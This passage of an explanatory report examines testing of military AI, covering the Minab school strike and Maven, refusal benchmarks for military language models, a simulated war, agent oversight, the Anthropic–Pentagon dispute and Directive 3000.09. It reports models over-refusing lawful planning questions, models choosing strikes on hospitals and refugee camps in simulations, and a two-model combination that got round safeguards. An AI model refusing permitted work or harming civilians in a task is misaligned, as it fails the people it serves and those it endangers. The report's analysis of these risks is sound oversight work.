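A second warning came closer to the decision. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings, contained in critical databases, that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that these alerts were part of the platform staff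 use to develop targets.

The alerts were about the age of the information, and no report describes one that mentioned a school. This matters legally because, according to Just Security, commanders are unlikely to be prosecuted for war crimes without evidence that they received a specific warning that the building was misclassified. It described a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law as more realistic, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. Evidence that commanders knowingly skipped a check would strengthen that charge.

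The distinction also matters for the design of alerts. Suppose a target list has 1,000 entries and software flags every entry that nobody has checked for three years. If 800 entries are that old, a commander who set aside every flagged entry would have only 200 targets left, and may stop reading the alerts. If the software instead compared each entry with public maps and flagged 15 possible schools and clinics, the alerts would be much harder to ignore.

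### The dispute over AI's role

More than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said people were to blame. They said the base was a fixed target that analysts had selected in advance, probably from a list compiled over decades. The military, they said, mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Staff would normally have rechecked each target in the last day or two before the strike, and if they noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or even an internet search could have revealed the school.

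This is good evidence against the idea that Maven found the school and marked it for attack. But the software may have affected the strike in other ways. Just Security suggests that Maven or a similar tool could have taken the wrong classification from the DIA's database and passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Officials have said that AI-assisted targeting software is unlikely to have played a role, and nobody has published evidence that this failure occurred.

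A later account, from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, puts more of the blame on how people used the software. The investigation cited officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review, and Erfan (2026) summarises its findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Staff used Maven to prepare and check target lists in minutes instead of hours, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian protection staff by about 90 per cent, leaving one person out of ten at Central Command, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Erfan's headline is misleading because the officials described a combination of old intelligence, staff cuts and too much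 reliance on AI.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Adding them was not necessarily an admission of a defect. But if users believed that Maven checked the age and consistency of its data, and Palantir believed that someone else did, then nobody was checking, which a safety engineer would call a hazard even if the software met its specification.

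The CNN and Bloomberg accounts do not fully match, because in one commanders received a warning from the database and in the other staff received none from Maven. Both could be true if the platform flagged the record's age but no software compared the record with images or maps. The Pentagon's report might settle this.

### The state of the inquiry

By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible for the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators still had to establish why the strike had relied on outdated information and who had failed to verify it. The Pentagon then assigned a formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to a need to look further into failures going back years.

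The military normally also assesses a strike in three stages. The first two, which establish what the weapon hit and how much damage it did, took less than a week. In the third, DIA analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered this stage. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, while the official said the formal investigation replaced the third stage. Central Command shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, so commanders still bombing Iran could not use it to avoid a similar mistake.

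On 13 July, 24 senators joined a letter led by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand demanding that the Pentagon release its report on the strike (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, *Cortez Masto, Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Report on U.S. Bombing*, 2026). President Trump, who had at one point blamed Iran for the strike, told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". In mid-October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). Crust News, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the report had been all but finished for months and would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

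### What better components would have changed

A more accurate missile would not have saved the school, because a Tomahawk flies to the coordinates that planners give it, and they gave it the school's. A perfect score on the kind of test used on Maven in 2024 would not have helped either, because the building was already on the target list because of an old record, and nobody needed software to find it. A perfect recogniser could have prevented the strike only if someone had run it on that building, set it to look for signs of civilian use, and acted on the result.

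The age of records can matter more than the quality of either component. If 1% of the military buildings on a list change to civilian use each year, about 10 out of 1,000 will have changed a year after analysts last checked them. After ten years, about 96 will have changed (1,000 × (1 − 0.99^10)), and accurate missiles fired at every building on the list would hit all 96.

### Testing the whole chain

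American military doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the attack afterward. According to Just Security, the process that led to the Minab strike probably failed in the second phase, target development, when staff must confirm that an object is a lawful target and that the information about it is current. Maven's image recognition scores measure performance on one step of that phase, and a missile's accuracy measures one part of a later phase.

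Testers could examine the whole process with planted errors. They would take a copy of the target database and insert 300 records of buildings that have changed use, such as schools on former military land, among several thousand genuine targets. Ordinary staff would then prepare a day's strikes. With invented results, the count might look like this:

| Stage | Planted records still on the list |
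|---|---:|
| Start | 300 |
| Automatic comparison with public maps | 90 |
| Analysts study recent images | 12 |
| Legal review of the written file | 12 |
| Commander's approval | 12 |

The final error rate for changed buildings is 12 out of 300, or 4 per cent. The table shows that the lawyer and the commander removed nothing, because both relied on a file that already contained the mistake. Just Security makes this point about Minab, where a legal review based on the DIA's classification could not have exposed the error. If none of the 300 records had got through, testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such records would do so under the conditions of the exercise. Testers should also count the genuine targets that staff reject, because a team that approved nothing would get a perfect safety score.

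The exercise would have to resemble the first day of a war. Staff who catch nearly every planted error at 50 targets a day may miss many at 1,000, so the exercise should run at both speeds, with the number of staff the headquarters will actually have. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Testing both speeds would show at what pace approval stops catching mistakes.

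Testers could also enter a correction in one intelligence tool and measure how long it takes to reach the target list. The analyst's 2019 note had not reached it after more than six years. They could issue alerts and record who overrides them and why. After a simulated first strike, they could report that children are sheltering in the building and see whether anyone can stop the next missile. It is still unknown whether anyone at Central Command reassessed the school between strikes.

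Such an exercise is imperfect because staff who know that testers have planted errors will look harder than usual, and testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Commanders may also object that careful checks take time. That objection is fair for a mobile launcher that may drive away within minutes, but weak for a building that had been on a list for years. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 fixed targets against a recent image, a public map and the internet would take about 167 hours. Twenty-one analysts could do that in one working day, before the war began.

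## Benchmarks for language models in military use

Armies also use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can summarise intelligence reports, answer questions about doctrine and draft plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists contracts from June and July 2025 between the Pentagon and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for work that includes planning and targeting. Most safety benchmarks for these models assume that the user is a member of the public.

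### Scoring refusals

To test a public chatbot, researchers write a list of harmful requests, enter them one at a time and count each refusal as a success. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test of this kind on the law of war, in which eight models received 322 requests, such as asking for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent.

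This scoring is reasonable for a public product. The developer doesn't know who is typing, and a person who gets no answer to an innocent question usually loses little.

A military planner can lose much more from a refusal. Suppose she is preparing an attack on an ammunition store and asks a model how far a certain bomb's fragments are likely to fly, because a clinic is 300 metres away. Her question is lawful, and the duty to take precautions practically requires her to ask it. If the model refuses because the question concerns a bomb, she may have to guess, and patients could die if she guesses wrong. A test that counts every refusal as a success would give the model credit for this refusal.

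A model that answers every request is also unsafe, since it would help an officer who wanted to attack a clinic. Testers therefore need to use both lawful and unlawful requests.

| | Model helps | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful request | Correct, if the answer is accurate | Error: the user has to guess or look elsewhere |
| Unlawful request | Error: the answer may contribute to a crime | Correct |

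A model can get a perfect score by refusing everything if a test contains only unlawful requests, or by refusing nothing if it contains only lawful ones. The Intercept (2026) reported that Pentagon paperwork describes OpenAI models for national security as having "minimal refusal rates". Both parties reportedly deny that the final contract included this wording. A requirement for minimal refusals would be incomplete, because it sets no limit on help with unlawful requests.

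Most requests at a headquarters are probably lawful, so even a low rate of wrong refusals can produce many of them. Suppose staff make 10,000 requests in a month, of which 50 are unlawful, and the model refuses 98 per cent of the unlawful requests and 5 per cent of the lawful ones. It will help with one unlawful request and refuse about 500 lawful ones. Whether this is a good balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as it does for a Patriot crew. Nobody can undo an unlawful attack, while a planner who is wrongly refused can often phone a colleague.

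Some requests don't fit the table, because their lawfulness depends on facts the model doesn't have. An officer who asks for the best time to bomb a bridge may want to cut a supply route or to kill the refugees crossing the bridge. The best response may be a question or a warning, and a scorer who can only choose between help and refusal would have to misclassify either one.

### Counting refusals as errors

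Several recent benchmarks measure how often models refuse legitimate military questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics, and counted any refusal as a failure. The highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent, or nine questions, and 15 of the models refused none. Average accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 per cent.

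The refusal rates are low partly because reviewers removed violent wording to keep keyword filters from causing refusals. The questions also test knowledge of a rule more than the ability to apply it. In one question, an attack is likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct option only restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. A model can choose that option without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, a question with no agreed answer.

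*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports far more refusals. The researchers tested 31 general-purpose models and three military ones on questions written by military veterans. The models answered between 1.5 and 66.7 per cent of the questions. Some deflected, replying without either answering or openly refusing, so counting only outright refusals would have missed part of the problem. Others returned blank responses, probably because of the hosting service's filters, so an army that hosts the model itself could get different results.

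The two benchmarks' results differ so much largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. Johns and colleagues removed wording that might provoke a refusal, while the veterans' test concentrated on questions models were likely to refuse. Neither result predicts how often a model would refuse in ordinary staff work. To estimate that, testers would need a random sample of the questions staff actually ask, and lawyers to mark which are lawful.

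Refusals can depend more on a request's vocabulary than on its purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* analyses 2,390 examples from an American student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused defensive requests that contained security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. The setting was civilian, but military staff can hardly avoid such keywords. Johns and colleagues suspected that "engage" and "hostile intent" had triggered some of the refusals in their own test.

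*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals separately from compliance with the law. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945 and asked for a course of action in each.

| Models | Scenarios refused | Legal constraints respected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three leading commercial models | 8–18% | 85–92% |
| Three large open models | 3–5% | 76–82% |
| Three small models run on a laptop | 1–2% | 31–39% |

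Li and colleagues conclude that refusal rates are "completely decoupled" from legal compliance. Their figures don't support this across all nine models, since the three that refused most often had the best legal compliance and the three that refused least had the worst. The commercial models showed no such pattern. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, but Claude complied with the law slightly more often. The evidence that refusals were poorly targeted is stronger. The commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the scenarios set in the former Soviet Union, though these involved similar violence.

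Three AI judges scored compliance using checklists written by experts in military law. All three were also among the models tested, so they were partly scoring their own answers, but the gap between large and small models is too wide to dismiss for that reason. Compression made the small models less compliant. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent when it was stored at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision. An army that compresses a model to fit a portable computer should therefore test the compressed version.

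### A simulated war

Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined what models choose to attack when they direct a simulated war, whereas refusal tests measure how a model responds to a request. The study tested GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Each simulation began with an aerial crisis among six unnamed countries, all played by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. In each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, and a separate AI component summarised the results before the next turn. Each model went through 30 simulations, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

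Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall counted the strikes in each simulation to measure legal risk. A strike on a civilian target breaches the duty of distinction. A strike on a dual-use target may be lawful, but the attacker must first assess proportionality.

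To measure moral risk, Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, based on the average of three real attacks from the previous ten years. The number was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Drinkall then calculated the average expected casualties per strike and recorded the worst strike in each simulation.

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
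|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulations with a civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.03–4.91 | 0.41–2.59 | 0.11–1.69 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

LLaMA and Gemini were the only models whose numbers of civilian strikes differed statistically significantly from each other, and no models differed significantly in dual-use strikes. The average expected harm per dual-use or civilian strike was 28.4 casualties for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across all models, this average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the simulations to 27.7 in the last five. The region had no significant effect on civilian strikes, though Gemini chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

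GPT-4o refused nearly all the openly unlawful requests in the earlier experiment, yet it struck a civilian target in about a third of these simulations. The results are compatible, partly because each simulation gives the model many chances to choose such a strike. Six countries playing 14 turns make 84 sets of choices. If each set independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of including a civilian strike, about 34 per cent of simulations would contain at least one.

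Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes on it may have encouraged aggression, but the models did not choose at random. A simulation allowed up to 252 actions, and random choices would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, compared with LLaMA's 3.47. Officers might have chosen no civilian strikes, but Drinkall did not test any people, so the study does not show whether the models behaved worse than humans would have.

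The casualty measure is also flawed because it averages casualties per strike, so a more destructive campaign can score better. One strike on a railway station gives an average of 30, while 20 strikes on bridges give an average of 5 but a total of 100. The measure's fixed values ignore the time of day and any warning to civilians. Drinkall presents the results as a comparison of three public models in one invented crisis, and all three models have since been superseded. The results are good evidence that a refusal test can miss dangerous choices, but weak evidence of how a military system would behave in 2026.

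### When a model acts over many steps

An AI agent is a system built around a model that pursues a goal over many steps. It may choose its own sources, operate other software, remember earlier work and delegate tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and found that agents weaken eight assumptions behind these practices.

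One assumption is that a few tested cases can represent a group of similar ones. Testers rely on it because they cannot try every case. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving a maintenance unit and, an hour before an attack, moving the unit that screens the main force. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might try only the harmless one and miss the one that leaves the main force exposed.

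Testers also have to examine the agent's whole path, including its sources, the order of its actions and any irreversible steps, because the final plan may be acceptable even if a step along the way was dangerous. They need to repeat each trial, since an agent can take different paths from the same starting point. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without error only about 61 per cent of the time.

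Testing each component separately is not enough. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3 per cent of malicious requests when attacked alone. An attacker who used the two together obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time.

Their main remedy is to make narrower claims and set operating limits. Makers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and speeds a vehicle is designed for, and a military agent's role could be limited in a similar way. Separate software could then block certain actions unless an authorised person had approved them. Such software can check whether a named officer has approved a strike much more easily than it can check whether a plan fits the commander's intent. War is also harder to describe in advance than road traffic, and an enemy will try to push the agent outside its limits.

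An agent with a memory can change after deployment, as weapons that learn in the field do. One proposed check is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, give it a sample of the same live inputs, and compare its behaviour with that of the deployed agent.

Handing work over to people creates further problems. In one scenario, an officer coming on watch receives an agent's picture of the sea, which does not separate what sensors observed from what the agent inferred. In another, officers approve recommendations at a pace the agent sets. A rising approval rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the officers have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when officers reject a recommendation and why, but they leave testing human supervision to later research.

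To test supervision, testers could adapt the planted-error exercise described for target lists, using bad recommendations in place of outdated records. They could also switch the agent off halfway through a mission and measure how long the staff took to regain control. Richard and colleagues ran no trials. They relied on public documents and a dozen interviews, so they may have missed better methods that some armed forces keep secret.

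### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over the reliability of language models in weapons reached the courts. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had a $200 million Pentagon contract. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the company was willing to help the American military but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human involvement. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because it thought current models were not reliable enough for them.

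The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI for any lawful purpose. Mills (2026), in *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use*, reports the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's position created unacceptable operational uncertainty. The concern is serious because a commander who plans around software needs to know that it will work, and elected governments, not suppliers, answer for military decisions. But a product may not be reliable enough for every lawful use, and the manufacturer may know its faults better than the buyer does.

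The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the company sued in March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order also covered instructions to federal agencies to cut ties with the company and to military contractors to stop unrelated business with it. But the ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

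A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found "ample support" for it, that one judge dissented, and that Anthropic was considering its options. The court was not reviewing Lin's judgment, because it does not hear appeals from California. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. The cases concerned what the government may do to a supplier and did not determine how reliable Claude would be in a weapon.

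### Testing a claim of "not reliable enough"

To test the claim, Anthropic and the Pentagon would first have to agree on the software version, the task, the operating conditions and a limit for each kind of error. Attacking armoured vehicles in an empty desert and picking out individual fighters in a city would need separate trials, and Claude might pass one and fail the other.

Existing benchmarks cannot show whether a weapon controlled by a language model is safe. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 respected 92 per cent of the legal constraints. The scenarios were built around legal dilemmas, and the model was writing plans, not controlling a weapon, so the 8 per cent failure rate, which would be alarming in a weapon, does not show how a weapon would perform. A relevant trial would test the complete weapon, including its sensors, against people playing an enemy who tries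 to deceive it.

Showing that a system is too unreliable can take much less testing than showing that it is reliable enough. Suppose the agreed limit is one wrongful attack per 1,000 encounters with people or objects that are not targets. If the system makes five wrongful attacks in 1,000 independent encounters, the testers can reject it, because a system that met the limit would make five or more less than 1 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the limit, they would need about 3,000 such encounters with no wrongful attacks. They would also have to count missed targets.

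The same trials should include human crews working without the model and crews using it as an adviser. If the model alone made more wrongful attacks than either group, Anthropic would have strong evidence for keeping a person in control. If it made fewer, the Pentagon could fairly say that Anthropic's standard was stricter than the Pentagon's standard for soldiers. Anthropic could still point out that every copy of the model might share the same flaw.

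An independent organisation would have to run the trials, with access to both the model and realistic military scenarios. It should publish the limits beforehand, so neither side could change them after seeing the results. Even a clear pass would address only the objection about reliability. People who believe a machine should never decide to kill would still object, as would those who worry about who answers for its mistakes.

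## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out the US Department of Defense's rules for deciding when an autonomous weapon is reliable enough to use. It replaced a version from November 2012. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change". He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

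On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the same order required the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 version remains the latest public statement of the rules.

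### A definition of safety

The directive's stated purpose is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. These include attacks on the wrong person or object and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A failure is any inability to perform "as intended or designed", whether the cause is a coding error, a decoy, jamming or a confused operator. A recognition error therefore counts as a failure even if every part works.

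This is effectively a definition of safety. A weapon could satisfy it by never firing, so the glossary specifies that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not "never engaging targets". The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It requires stronger evidence where an unintended engagement would do more harm. This resembles the threshold for firing a Patriot, which weights errors by their consequences, but officials have to choose the weights.

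The definition is broader than the engineers' idea of a mishap. The drone that killed people queuing at a clinic would arguably have caused an unintended engagement, because the deaths far exceeded what the law allows. Several kinds of harm still fall outside it:

- Civilian deaths that the commander accepted, and that the law and the rules of engagement permit, do not count.
- A missed threat, such as the Scud at Dhahran, does not count either.
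- If commanders choose a target because of a false record, the weapon hits what they selected. On a literal reading, the strike on the school in Minab was an intended engagement, although nobody has suggested that the commanders meant to attack a school.
- A deliberate attack on civilians is intended, so only the separate duty to obey the law of war covers it.

The directive also excludes mines, unexploded munitions, cyber weapons and any system that is not a weapon. Software that only recommends targets probably belongs in the last group, unless it forms part of a weapon system.

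### Who must approve a weapon

The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that an operator sends after a particular column of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the column is a specific group. The same drone is autonomous if the operator tells it to search a valley and attack any tank of a certain model, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

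Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

The first review deals mainly with designs and plans. Officials must verify that the weapon can finish an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. The design and plan for use must also account for "risks to non-targets". The later review requires test results, trained operators, a full legal review and a system for monitoring the weapon in service. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures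 requires a new review.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only equipment and an operator can stop them;
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

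The exemption for defensive weapons waives only the additional review by senior officials, so these weapons must still undergo testing and legal review. The reason for it is obvious, since a base under missile attack needs a fast response, and equipment is easier to recognise than a combatant. But the exemption would probably cover a Patriot guarding an air base in automatic mode, even though Patriots made some of the best-documented wrongful engagements. Senior officials reviewing the Patriot might have asked why its identification system performed so badly in exercises.

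The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A provision of the 2026 defence act, reproduced by ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires the secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons.

Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 congressional research report stating that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon. On this evidence, the process may be strict and have discouraged weak proposals, or the armed forces may be avoiding it by classifying their weapons as semi-autonomous.

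### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each target. An officer might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hour and the type of target before launch, then let the weapon select and attack individual targets.

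This flexibility is defensible, because a rule strict enough for a planned strike on a house could leave a crew unable to defend itself in a missile attack. But the standard sets no minimum, so it is hard to fail. If a weapon gives its operator eight seconds to stop an attack, the Pentagon could call that appropriate because the threat is fast, even if the operator can do little in that time.

Testers can measure part of what the phrase covers. For example, they could stage false alarms and record how often operators notice the mistake and stop the weapon in time. If trained operators need 15 seconds to recognise a mistake and the weapon fires after eight, they will rarely be able to stop it. The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions off. Whether eight seconds of supervision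 is enough for a particular kind of target is still a policy decision.

### From development tests to operational tests

Testing begins with verification and validation, in which engineers check that the hardware and software meet their specification and suit their purpose. Developmental tests measure performance while the design can still change. In operational tests, military users try the weapon under realistic conditions. The directive requires all these steps even for weapons the Pentagon buys through a fast-track process.

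| Stage | Evidence it can give | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the software meets its requirements and resists known cyberattacks | Whether the requirements describe a real battlefield |
| Developmental tests | Error rates under controlled conditions, and which conditions cause errors | How ordinary crews and a resourceful enemy change those rates |
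| Operational tests | How the weapon, its crew and its procedures work together | Rare errors, because realistic trials are few and expensive |
| Tests after changes | Whether an update has damaged safety features | Problems that the selected tests do not exercise |
| Monitoring in service | What happens in actual use | Errors that nobody notices or reports |

The more realistic a test is, the fewer times an army can usually run it. Suppose developers show the tank-hunting drone's software 6,000 independent recordings of civilian vehicles, and it mistakes none for a tank. They can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate on such recordings is below one in 2,000. Soldiers then fly the drone in an exercise where it meets 60 civilian vehicles and again makes no mistakes. This result is much more relevant to war, but it shows, with the same confidence, only that the error rate is below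 about 5 per cent. A drone that attacked one civilian vehicle in 50 would still have about a 30 per cent chance of making no mistakes in the exercise.

Simulation can supply the missing numbers if it resembles the field. Testers can check this by using the simulator to predict the exercise's results beforehand. If it predicts that the drone will find nine out of ten tanks and the drone finds only five, even a million simulated flights are poor evidence of how the drone will perform in the field.

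The directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This requires the people playing the enemy to see how the drone performed, change their tactics and try again. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises from the interaction of parts and that the designers did not foresee, though no test can prove that none remains.

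Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. This is partly for safety, since the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late. But each correction produces a version that nobody has fully tested, so changes made after the initial operational tests require checks that "critical safety features have not been degraded".

Those checks depend on how the update changes the weapon's operating states. Suppose the drone can be searching, attacking, returning or waiting to regain a lost signal. These four states have 12 possible transitions between them. If an update adds a fifth state, following a moving vehicle, there are 20. Engineers may forbid most of these, but a mistake that let the drone go directly from waiting for a signal to attacking could be deadly. The new state needs its own tests, and changes to the permitted transitions may require operational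 tests of the whole system.

### What the auditors found

GAO, the congressional audit office, published two reports in 2026 that help to compare these rules with practice. For the October report, it surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some identify targets, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the answers.

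Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Finding risks is one purpose of testing, and a team that reports none may not have looked, so this is less worrying than two other answers. Four officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

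Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten answers are too few to show how common these problems are. Even if the ten were a random sample, the share of all projects with misaligned requirements could be from about 12 to 74 per cent. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not formal rules. The distinction matters less for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires their AI to be consistent with the strategy that the Pentagon prepared under that memo. The directive also requires monitoring.

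The Pentagon division that helps staff learn the guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. GAO thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October.

GAO's June report concerns the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently judges whether new weapons work before they reach troops. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route in February 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. Staff at the office warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

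In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. By September it had recovered to 45 posts. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, with some removed for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or completed testing. Even so, the number of programmes per post rose from about two to nearly four, and many of the remaining staff took on weapons outside their expertise. The cuts also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

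GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault as a result, and Defense News does not report how many of the 110 programmes involve autonomy. The armed services must still test the other 95 or so, but the service that wants the weapon is then the main judge of whether it has passed.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims for an "AI-first" force. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) quotes the strategy's instruction to work on "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" and its plan to use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it). In a speech that month, Hegseth defended faster fielding by arguing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment",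 meaning AI that does not do quite what its makers or users want.

This is a serious argument, because soldiers can die while a useful weapon is still in testing. Suppose an anti-drone gun would save two lives a month, so three more months of testing would mean six more deaths. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the gun has a flaw that would kill 100 people, and the tests would reveal it, testing saves ten lives on average and is worth the delay. If the chance is 5 per cent, testing saves five, and the army should field the gun early. Hegseth could therefore be right about some weapons but not others. Telling which requires an estimate of how likely a serious flaw is, and independent testers provide that estimate.

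Critics dispute his view of the danger. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision of the directive could put American troops and their allies at risk, and asked how he would mitigate any shortening of testing. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the test office "reckless and damaging". Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. The staffing figures support the critics better than that contract dispute, which is weak evidence about how the Pentagon tests its weapons.

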